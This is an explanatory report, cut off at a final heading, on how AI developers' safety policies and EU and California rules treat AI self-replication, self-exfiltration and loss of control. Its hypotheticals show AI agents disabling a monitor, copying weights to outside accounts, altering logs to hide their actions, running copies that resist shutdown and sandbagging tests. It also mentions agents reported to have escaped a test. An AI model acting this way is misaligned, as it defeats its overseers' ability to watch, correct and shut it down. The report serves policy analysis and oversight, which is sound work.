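# Self-replication and evasion of control in AI regulation after developers downgraded them

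## What did developers stop tracking, and what do the terms mean?

In the study of AI risk, self-replication means an AI model making working copies of itself. This is a concern because people normally deal with a misbehaving program by switching it off, which becomes much harder if copies are running on machines they don't know about. When the leading AI developers began publishing policies on severe risks in 2023, they treated signs of this ability as a reason to tighten security or stop development. Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each removed replication as a separate trigger for these measures. But the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), both completed in 2025, still cover self-replication, loss of control or a model's escape from its developer's control.

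The companies' changes were narrower than "dropping" self-replication, and they differed from one company to the next. Their meaning also depends on terms that people tend to use loosely.

### The terms

Many of the terms concern a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

*Self-replication* is a model making any working copy of itself, on the developer's own computers or elsewhere, whether or not anyone asked for it. *Self-exfiltration* is a model moving its own weights out of secure storage. *Autonomous replication and adaptation* (ARA) is the developers' older and more demanding term for a model copying itself, acquiring resources such as money and computing power, and adapting to keep running without human help. *Loss of control*, in the EU Code, means humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut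 down a model. *Evading control* is California's statutory phrase for a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a company has an AI agent (a model that can act on a computer by itself) fixing bugs on a server while a monitoring program checks its commands. If the monitor blocks a fix, and the agent disables the monitor and carries on, it has evaded control without copying itself. If an engineer instead asks the agent to install a second copy of itself on a spare machine, and it does, it has self-replicated, but the engineer is still in control because they can switch off both copies.

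If the agent uploads its weights to an outside storage account, it has exfiltrated itself, but there is no second working model until someone or something runs the file. ARA means that the agent also rents a server, starts the copy, pays the bill with money it earns online, and moves to another host when the hosting company closes the account. Loss of control depends on what the operators can still do. If they notice the disabled monitor within a minute and shut the agent down, it has evaded control only briefly, and they have not lost control of it. They could also lose control of an agent that never copied itself, if it entrenched itself so deeply in the company's systems that nobody could remove it.

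"Copy" is also ambiguous, because an agent can be copied without its model's weights. One test task that Anthropic (2023) published with its first safety policy was to write a simple worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine. The worm had to leave a working agent on each infected machine, but these agents did their reasoning by sending requests to Anthropic's paid service, so the weights never left the company. Anthropic could still stop all of these agents by refusing their requests, which would not work against a model that had copied its weights to outside machines.

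### What a threshold does

A voluntary safety framework is a developer's own policy on severe risks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example that September. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had published theirs by December 2025, and nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds.

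To set a threshold, a company first describes a threat model, meaning a plausible route from something a model can do to a catastrophe. It then picks the level of ability that would make that route possible and writes down in advance how it will respond if a model reaches that level, usually by protecting the weights more strongly and limiting who can use the model and how. Since a model can reach the threshold partway through training, the company wants its tests to give a warning before that happens. In 2023, Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, and aimed for a sixfold safety margin. If the safeguards aren't ready when a test gives a warning, the company has promised to wait.

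A threshold is a conditional promise that if a model has a certain ability, the company will take certain steps before going further. A company that deletes a threshold can still test for the ability and worry about it, but is no longer obliged to act on the result. Because the company made the promise to itself, it can also revise it. At Anthropic, the board had to approve revisions, after consultation with an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

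### Anthropic: a threshold becomes a checkpoint

Anthropic organised version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 19 September 2023, around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. It classed its models at the time as ASL-2. A model would move up to ASL-3 if it showed either a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse or "autonomous replication in the lab".

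For the replication trigger, Anthropic drew up five sample tasks, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. Besides writing the worm, the model had to set up a fake version of Anthropic's own service that collects customers' access keys, plant a backdoor in an open language model, break into a badly secured server, and add an administration page to a piece of web software. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic would then pause training unless it already had the ASL-3 containment measures in place. Those were mostly security measures, meant to make non-state attackers unlikely to steal the model's weights and to make theft expensive for states.

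Only the worm task involves copying an agent. Anthropic chose the tasks as simpler precursors of real-world replication, and wrote that an ASL-3 model would probably be unable to persist in the real world, or to get past even simple security and steal its own weights. The full ability to replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely appears in the policy only as part of an early guess about ASL-4. Anthropic did once have a threshold for self-replicating AI, but it applied to models that were still some way short of being able to self-replicate.

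Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024, turned the ARA threshold into a "checkpoint". Anthropic reasoned that these capabilities, at the levels it had first considered, would not require ASL-3 safeguards. It had set the old threshold to have *some* threshold in place while it learned more about the threats.

The checkpoint is the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, which is the same difficulty as in 2023. Reaching it would now prompt further testing and faster preparation, rather than automatically bringing in stronger safeguards. Anthropic also said it would aim to have met the ASL-3 security standard by then, or be close to it. In defining the checkpoint, Anthropic still described future systems that earn their own revenue and use it to run copies of themselves in operations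 that are hard to shut down.

The new threshold in version 2.0 was for AI research. A model would cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or by speeding up progress so much that two years' worth happened in one. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year on average from 2018 to 2024. Two years of growth at that rate is 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the blog post that accompanied the policy, presented AI research and weapons of mass destruction as the two key thresholds and did not mention replication.

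In *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected at the time that apart from a parenthesis on replication, the new policy had nothing on self-exfiltration, scheming (a model secretly working against its developer) or control. The reader also complained that Anthropic had replaced "containment" with mere "security". The point about containment is right. In 2023 Anthropic counted a model escaping by itself during internal use as a containment risk, but it wrote the 2024 security standards with malicious people in mind. This change matters less than it might because, as the reader conceded in the same post, the old ASL-3 measures did little about escape anyway. The rest of the complaint is slightly too strong. At the AI research threshold, Anthropic also expected to require a strong argument about the risk of models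 pursuing misaligned goals, which is at least related to scheming.

Two small revisions in 2025 kept this arrangement. In March, version 2.1 split the AI research threshold in two. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective 14 May, kept the checkpoint and gave autonomous replication as the example of another capability that might deserve similar attention. By then, Anthropic had removed from that passage a promise to update its list of thresholds on reaching the checkpoint, but had made a more general commitment to re-examine the list whenever it moves up to a new set of safeguards. Version 2.2 stayed in force until February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026).

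### Google DeepMind: the autonomy level goes

Google DeepMind's threshold was the closest of the three companies' to ARA proper. Version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, placed a model at "Autonomy level 1" if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". The company treated this as a misuse risk. Its concern was that a bad actor with such a model would be hard to constrain, because lack of money or hardware wouldn't slow their activity. It left misaligned AI, meaning systems that act against people of their own accord, to a future version.

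Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set out several grades of security and deployment measures but did not yet match them to particular thresholds. Beyond a general promise to hold back until suitable measures were ready, it did not specify what reaching Autonomy level 1 would require. The company hoped to implement the framework by early 2025. On 4 February 2025 it published version 2.0, which did not include the autonomy level.

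Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) gives the explanation in one footnote. The company wrote that most of the advanced risk now fell under its section on misalignment. For misuse, it saw no need for heightened deployment measures and thought that security at about level 2 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND would be adequate.

The security part of that explanation explains little of the decision by itself, because Google DeepMind also recommended security level 2 for its thresholds on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks in the same document, and it kept those thresholds. The decision must therefore rest on the other two parts, the judgement that deployment needed no extra safeguards and the transfer to the misalignment section.

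But the misalignment section, which covers somewhat different ground, defined two levels of "instrumental reasoning" for Google DeepMind's models. A model reaches level 1 when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. The remedy is an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. At level 2 that monitor is no longer enough, and the company was still researching what to do instead. Neither level depends on whether the model can rent a server, earn money or start a copy of itself, so a model could be good at all of those and still not be stealthy enough to meet either definition.

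Google DeepMind then weakened this replacement. In version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on 22 September, the company called its misalignment levels illustrative only and set no criteria for deciding whether a risk at those levels is acceptable. In February it had listed the monitor for use in high-stakes deployments where a model might undermine human control. In September it said only that a monitor "may be applied" in such deployments inside the company. Version 3.0 does cover self-exfiltration, as an added reason to guard the weights of models that cross a different threshold, the one for accelerating AI research. Google DeepMind noted that the security measures for those models also protect against a model exfiltrating itself.

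### OpenAI: ARA becomes a research topic

In the December 2023 beta version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI (2023) tracked four kinds of risk, including "model autonomy", and graded each low, medium, high or critical. A model was critical on autonomy if it could "survive and replicate in the wild" at a profit with minimal human instruction, exfiltrate itself despite the security in place at the time, or do AI research with no human help. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would develop further only models that scored high or lower. It had therefore promised to stop developing any model that could replicate in the wild, unless safeguards brought the score down.

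On 15 April 2025, OpenAI split model autonomy into three categories in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). AI self-improvement became a "tracked category", which means that OpenAI measures it for every major release and has thresholds that trigger safeguards. OpenAI put autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) and "long-range autonomy" (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction) on a new list of "research categories". It said the threat models for these two were not yet mature enough for the scrutiny a tracked category gets, although the two might qualify later.

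A research category commits OpenAI to further study but sets no capability threshold that triggers safeguards. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described these categories as areas that could pose risks of severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. OpenAI committed to developing threat models and tests for them, and added in the framework itself that it would publish summaries of its findings where feasible. For long-range autonomy, it also requires a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model has high or critical capability in any tracked category. For ARA, the only listed response is to make it a tracked category.

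OpenAI defines ARA as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources to maintain and expand its own operations, and commit illegal acts that together amount to severe harm. OpenAI sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition applies whether the model acts on instructions or on its own initiative, but only if it does all this without using capabilities from the tracked categories. A model that spreads by breaking into other people's servers would presumably fall under cybersecurity, where thresholds still apply. That leaves a fairly narrow case for ARA, in which a model rents what it needs, earns money and commits fraud, and causes severe harm without any notable hacking.

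The definition makes the downgrade look milder than it did at first, at least for the kinds of replication that depend on cyberattacks. It doesn't change the picture for self-exfiltration, which a threshold used to name explicitly. None of the high or critical definitions in the three tracked categories mentions it. The closest is a remark under cybersecurity, where OpenAI warned about models that can get past monitoring or sandboxes (the closed environments in which developers run and test models). It wrote that this ability, combined with long-range autonomy, could compromise OpenAI's capacity to track and mitigate all the other risks.

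### The rest of the field

Smaller and later entrants differed in which threats they tracked. In its December 2025 survey, METR still listed ARA among the threat models of Magic, a company that develops coding models, and loss of control among those of xAI and the Korean internet company Naver. Microsoft had a category for "advanced autonomy", which includes AI research. Across the twelve policies, METR found that the three most common threat models were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. It listed autonomous replication among the capabilities that only some companies evaluate. Anthropic had reversed the priority of replication and AI research since 2023, when it made early signs of replication a trigger for ASL-3 and included autonomous AI research only in its guesses about ASL-4.

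## What does the EU text say about self-replication, and what must a provider do?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law. It requires companies with the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but leaves most of the detail open. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, supplies that detail, and companies can choose whether to sign it. Both texts mention self-replication, but neither forbids it or sets a limit on it. A provider (the Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market) must assess the risk of people losing control of the model, and the Code lists self-replication as one way that might happen.

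### The Act and the Code

*Article 3*, on the European Commission's site, defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the provider to the businesses that build on the model and then to their customers.

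That definition doesn't mention copying, which comes up only in recital 110. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties themselves. *Recital 110*, published by the European Commission, lists risks that "international approaches" had identified by the time it was written, including weapons of mass destruction, hacking, disinformation and discrimination. The list also includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models".

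Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable.

The Code fills this gap. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is the relevant part here and applies only to models with systemic risk. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which hosts the official copy, the Commission reports that it and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance with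 the Act.

A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under the Act and must show by other means that it meets them. For companies that sign, the European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code, so in practice the Code's wording matters a great deal to them, even though it is voluntary. However, the drafters stated that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

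### From a risk to a source of risk

EU lawmakers took the phrase in recital 110 from a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the G7 governments issued in October 2023 under the Hiroshima process. The code listed models "making copies of themselves" as a risk, and the recital repeats the item almost word for word. This moved the phrase from a voluntary international code into the explanatory part of a binding law.

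Both of those lists treat self-replication as a separate risk, alongside hacking and biological weapons. The Code's first draft, published in November 2024, named loss of control as a systemic risk and listed automated AI research as a separate entry. The final text places both self-replication and automated research under loss of control.

The drafters also cut the number of commitments for models with systemic risk, from 16 in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, to ten in the final chapter. The third draft had no key performance indicators, which are numerical measures that outsiders could use to check whether a company was keeping a commitment, and the drafters told stakeholders not to expect any in the final version. These changes left more to each provider's judgement.

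At around the same time, the leading developers removed replication as a separate trigger and the Code's drafters placed it under a broader risk, loss of control. But the Code requires a signatory to assess loss of control for every model the chapter covers, whatever its own policy treats as a priority.

### The final wording

Every signatory to the Code must assess four "specified systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The drafters wrote that risks of losing control "may emerge from" self-replication, misalignment with human intent or values, self-reasoning, self-improvement, deception, resistance to having one's goals changed, power-seeking, and autonomously creating or improving AI.

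A separate appendix lists potential sources of systemic risk. The glossary defines a source as a factor that might give rise to systemic risk, alone or combined with others. The appendix covers a model's capabilities, its tendencies, and the circumstances in which people use it. Among the 14 capabilities, number 9 is evading human oversight, number 10 is self-replicating, self-improving or modifying the model's own implementation environment, and number 11 is automating AI research and development.

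Listing these separately is useful because a model can evade oversight without copying itself, or the reverse. But the two lists don't fully match. Evading oversight isn't among the eight origins of loss of control, where the closest item is deception. The glossary defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and gives the example of a model that notices a test and deliberately underperforms. An agent that openly cuts off its monitor is arguably not deceiving anyone. A provider could hardly use this mismatch as an excuse, since the Code's lists of sources are explicitly non-exhaustive, but it shows that the drafters weren't working from a single theory of how people lose control.

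The Code's glossary does not define self-replication, so it is unclear whether the term covers cases like the worm in Anthropic's 2023 test, which copied the agent but not the weights. A provider could reasonably take the term to mean only copying the weights, or making any working copy of the agent.

The EU text treats self-replication as a source of risk and not as a specified risk, so signatories have to consider it only as far as it bears on loss of control, which is a specified risk. For loss of control, they must write scenarios, estimate its probability and severity, define at least one measurable level of it, and hold the model back if the result is unacceptable. They don't have to do this separately for self-replication. A signatory may therefore find that its model copies itself easily and still release it, as long as it can justify the conclusion that people would stay in control.

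There is a good argument for this arrangement. A model with access to its own weights may need little more than ordinary computer skills to start a second copy. Self-replication therefore fits the Act's definition of systemic risk badly, because the risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The danger is that nobody can find the copy or switch it off, and the Code covers that. Treating replication as a source of risk also lets it count towards other risks. For example, a model that spreads by breaking into servers could contribute to the risk of cyber offence even if its operators had a working off switch.

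The drawback is that the Code contains no early warning specific to replication, such as Anthropic's 2023 threshold provided. A provider can still include a similar warning in its assessment of loss of control, but the Code doesn't require it to.

### One model, from training to release

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is training a model to work as a software agent with access to customers' cloud accounts. It first needs a Safety and Security Framework, which covers much of the same material as the developers' voluntary safety frameworks. The Framework must set points during training when the company will run quick tests, and forecast when one of its models will reach a higher level of risk than any of them has so far. The company must approve the Framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the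 AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Loss of control is on the compulsory list of risks, so the company doesn't have to identify it, but it does have to write scenarios for it. In one scenario, the agent obtains its own weights, copies them to a customer's cloud account and keeps running there after the company shuts down the original. In another, the agent alters the company's logging software, without copying itself, so that nobody sees what it is doing.

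The Code requires an appropriate number of scenarios, at an appropriate level of detail. The glossary defines "appropriate" roughly as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk, but the Code sets no minimum number and does not require a scenario about copying. Providers probably have more discretion here than anywhere else, because the rest of the assessment builds on the scenarios. A company that considers the logging scenario the only realistic one could do very little about replication. If the AI Office disagreed, it would have to argue from general principles, such as the drafters' instruction to interpret the list of risks in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of the harm.

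Next the company has to gather evidence. It looks at outside information, such as research papers and incident databases, and tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The testers have to draw out the model's full abilities and minimise the chance that it is deceiving them. They have to give it the kind of tools it will have in use, which in this case would include something like a customer's cloud account. They also need adequate access, which can include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and its written reasoning. The drafters considered 20 business days a suitable minimum for most evaluations.

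The company uses this evidence to estimate the probability and severity of harm. It can express the estimate in numbers or as a grade such as "moderate" or "critical".

The company then compares the model with its "systemic risk tiers", the levels it has defined in advance. The Code requires these tiers for specified risks such as loss of control. They must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. But each company writes its own tiers. One could define a tier as "copies its weights to an outside machine and restarts there in at least one of ten attempts". Another could choose "hides a forbidden action from the monitor in at least one of ten attempts". Both seem acceptable under the Code, and a model could reach either tier without being close to reaching the other.

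The requirement still constrains companies. The Code requires a signatory to describe and justify how it uses its tiers to decide what is acceptable, so Google DeepMind's illustrative misalignment levels, which have no acceptance criteria, would not be enough by themselves. A company also can't address loss of control by promising further research, as OpenAI did for autonomous replication and adaptation.

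The company may proceed only if the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that fail. This applies to developing and using the model as well as selling it, and the glossary defines "use" to include the company's own use. If the risk is not acceptable, the company would have to add safeguards and repeat the assessment. For the cloud agent, it might filter the agent's commands, release the agent to a small group of vetted customers first, or make it harder for the agent to interfere with its monitor. The Code offers examples like these but doesn't prescribe which to use.

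The company must normally give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. The company must explain in detail in the report why the risks are acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. It must also include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more. The company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company submits a shorter interim report without delay.

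For this step the Code also requires independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need them if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier model that already counts as safe. It also doesn't need them if it looked for qualified evaluators early and couldn't find any, for example after a public call that was open for 20 business days, but it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The company chooses the evaluators and has to explain its choice. Any reports they produce go into the Model Report.

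After release, the company has to monitor how the model behaves and give outside evaluators free access to it. It has to update the Model Report if something seriously undermines the case for the model's safety, and the drafters gave near misses as an example. Even without such an event, it generally has to provide an update every six months for its most capable models.

So the company decides which scenarios matter, where to set the tiers and how much risk is tolerable, but it must assess loss of control and show its reasoning to the AI Office. It only has to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

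### Self-exfiltration gets a rule of its own

The Code is much more specific about a model that moves its own weights. The glossary defines "(self-)exfiltration" as access to, or transfer of, a model's weights or associated assets from secure storage, whether by the model itself or by someone without authorisation. This is broader than the usual meaning. On a literal reading, a model that opens its own weight files without permission has exfiltrated them, even if it never transfers them.

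The EU text classes self-exfiltration as an insider threat. In security work, that term usually covers disgruntled employees and spies, but the glossary extends it to hostile operations by AI models. Every signatory must set a security goal that covers insider threats, and one of the listed objectives is to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration. The listed method is to run models inside sandboxes such as virtual machines. A signatory may use another method if it achieves the same objective, but must justify the substitution in the Model Report.

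Several of the measures for protecting unreleased weights would also help against self-replication, although the drafters didn't present them that way. A company has to keep a register of every device and location that stores a copy. It also has to control who can copy the weights and set up alerts for when anyone copies them to a device it doesn't manage. If these measures worked, they would catch the cloud agent in the first scenario, but they might not catch an agent that uses weights already on the company's registered machines to start another copy of itself there.

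The security rules have two gaps. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, and the security duties end when a company publishes a model's weights. These exemptions make sense for theft, since there is little point in guarding a file that anyone can download or surpass with a free one, but they make less sense for loss of control. A model with public weights can copy itself by downloading them, without having to escape from secure storage. The duty to assess loss of control still applies to such a model if it counts as having systemic risk, but the assessment can't rely on the weights being locked away.

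### The five-day report

The Code's timetable for reporting serious incidents also covers self-exfiltration. The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, or reasonably suspects that the model caused the event.

| Event | Deadline for the first report | In the Act's definition of a serious incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
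| Serious cybersecurity breach, including self-exfiltration and cyberattacks | 5 days | No |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes |

In its first report, the company must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the company's response, as far as it knows them. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it.

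The last column of the table raises a problem. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the listed harms, and a cybersecurity breach isn't on the list. Under the Code's glossary, if Article 3 of the Act defines a term, that definition prevails.

The cloud agent could copy its weights to an outside storage account, and the company could find and delete the file two days later, with nobody hurt and no service disrupted. Would the company have five days to report this, or no duty to report it?

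One reading is that the drafters meant a serious breach to count as a serious incident in itself. That would explain why they gave it a separate line and why they mentioned self-exfiltration, which will often do no visible harm at first. The other reading is that the five-day line only sets a faster deadline for breaches that also lead to one of the Act's harms. A provider would then have five days instead of 15 to report a theft of weights that ends in serious damage to property, and wouldn't have to report a harmless theft at all. I think the text favours the second reading, because the Act's definition prevails, although the first is probably closer to what the drafters wanted.

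The company might still have to report if the escape itself counts as serious harm to property. According to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the seriousness of property damage under the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents depends on its economic impact, the cultural significance of the property and how permanent the damage is. The weights of a leading model are very valuable, and a leak is permanent if someone else has downloaded the file. But in this example the company still has its weights and has deleted the only escaped copy, so the argument for serious property harm is weak. It would be even harder to argue that the escape must be reported as a violation of fundamental rights, because the same guidance requires significant, large-scale interference with those rights.

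The draft guidance helps only indirectly, because the European Commission (2025) wrote it for what the Act calls high-risk AI systems. The Commission stated that the guidance does not cover reports about general-purpose models with systemic risk.

The Act's definition also refers to an AI *system*, whereas the safety chapter is about models. This shouldn't matter much for agents. The European Commission considers that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and also count as an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface. It is less clear whether the definition covers a model that misbehaves during training, before anyone has built a product around it.

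If the harmless escape isn't a serious incident, it is very likely a "near miss", which the glossary defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Near misses have no reporting deadline, but they can oblige a company to reassess its Framework and update its Model Report. The company must then send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of its approval. The AI Office would probably learn of the escape this way, but perhaps months later, because the Code allows a "reasonable" time for the update. A cautious company would report within five days anyway, since the signatories agreed that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

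Self-replication without exfiltration has no reporting deadline of its own. If an agent started 50 unauthorised copies of itself on its developer's computers, using weights already loaded there, the developer would have to report it only if the copies caused one of the listed harms or amounted to a serious breach.

### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews in August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that covers loss of control. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the list.

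The number of signatures is a little misleading, because the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signatories without such a model have taken on no duty to assess loss of control. But the three companies that removed their replication thresholds, counting Google DeepMind as part of Google, have all agreed to assess that risk.

### Enforcement since August 2026

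The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. It can now demand information, run its own tests on a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or order its withdrawal or recall. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is 1% or €7.5 million for ignoring a request for information or refusing access to a model, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

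In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission said it would start with technical discussions with providers rather than fines, and use its formal powers if discussions weren't enough. It has few staff for either task. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the powers took effect, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

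Still, the AI Office moved fairly quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. Companies whose models pose systemic risk got additional questions about their Article 55 duties, which the safety chapter spells out.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into another company's systems. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for providers to "get their advanced models under control" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

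In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, adds that the AI Office considered the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient. Virkkunen said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", but she listed more practical subjects for the requests, namely security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

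All of these are relevant to loss of control, and security includes the rules on self-exfiltration. But the Commission has not mentioned self-replication, or the tiers that companies have set for loss of control, in its public statements about the requests. It seems to be starting with the parts of the Code that are easiest to check. Whether a company used a sandbox or hired an outside evaluator is a question of fact, but the Code gives companies a lot of room to judge which scenarios are right.

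The Commission may also have to decide whether the Act applies to these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Article 3 gives some basis for doubt, because its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Signatories to the Code, however, commit to managing risks throughout a model's life, including during development. If the exclusion applied to a model in testing, a signatory could still be in breach of the Code, but the Commission would find it harder to fine the company under the Act.

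As of early December 2026, the Commission had found no breach and opened no formal case. It was "currently assessing" the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that proceedings could open that month, though the decision might slip into January.

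## What does California's SB 53 mean by a model evading control?

California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, is mainly a transparency law. The largest developers of advanced models must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report certain incidents to the state. A risk can count as catastrophic if it involves a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The law does not define that phrase or mention self-replication. It mentions copying only in the definition of "deploy", where a third party, such as a customer, does the copying.

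SB 53 covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

### Catastrophic risk, part by part

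AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things the law lists.

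The law doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material", or give a probability above which a risk counts. A developer would struggle to argue that nobody could foresee a model escaping control, because the legislature listed loss of control in the law's findings, alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. "Material" leaves more room for disagreement. Each company first judges for itself whether a risk is material, so one might count a 1-in-10,000 chance of a deadly escape while another dismissed it.

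The developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm, and that activity can be developing, storing, using or deploying the model. So the definition covers a model that escapes during training, even if the company never releases it. SB 53 is clearer here than the EU's AI Act, which leaves some doubt about models still in testing. The developer's activity doesn't have to be the only cause of the harm. But the law excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

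The harm threshold is high, but damage to intangible property counts toward it, and that probably covers data and model weights. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage or loss.

The words "single incident" matter more for self-replication than for most other risks. Suppose a model escapes and makes 10,000 copies of itself, and each copy steals $200,000 from a different business. The thefts total $2 billion, twice the $1 billion threshold. The state could argue that they all arose from one incident, the escape. The developer could argue that each theft was a separate incident, far below the threshold. The state's argument seems stronger because the harm only has to *arise from* a single incident, but the wording is ambiguous.

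The three kinds of conduct are:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of the developer or user.

The second and third overlap a good deal. A model that breaks into servers to house its copies is carrying out a cyberattack, and one that steals money to pay for servers is committing theft. The third also covers cases where the model commits no crime on the list, or where a human is overseeing it to some extent. For example, a model running part of a power grid might block its operators' attempts to stop it, then cause a deadly blackout by mistake. The blackout would be neither a cyberattack nor a murder, but the model would have evaded control.

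### Does evading control include self-replication?

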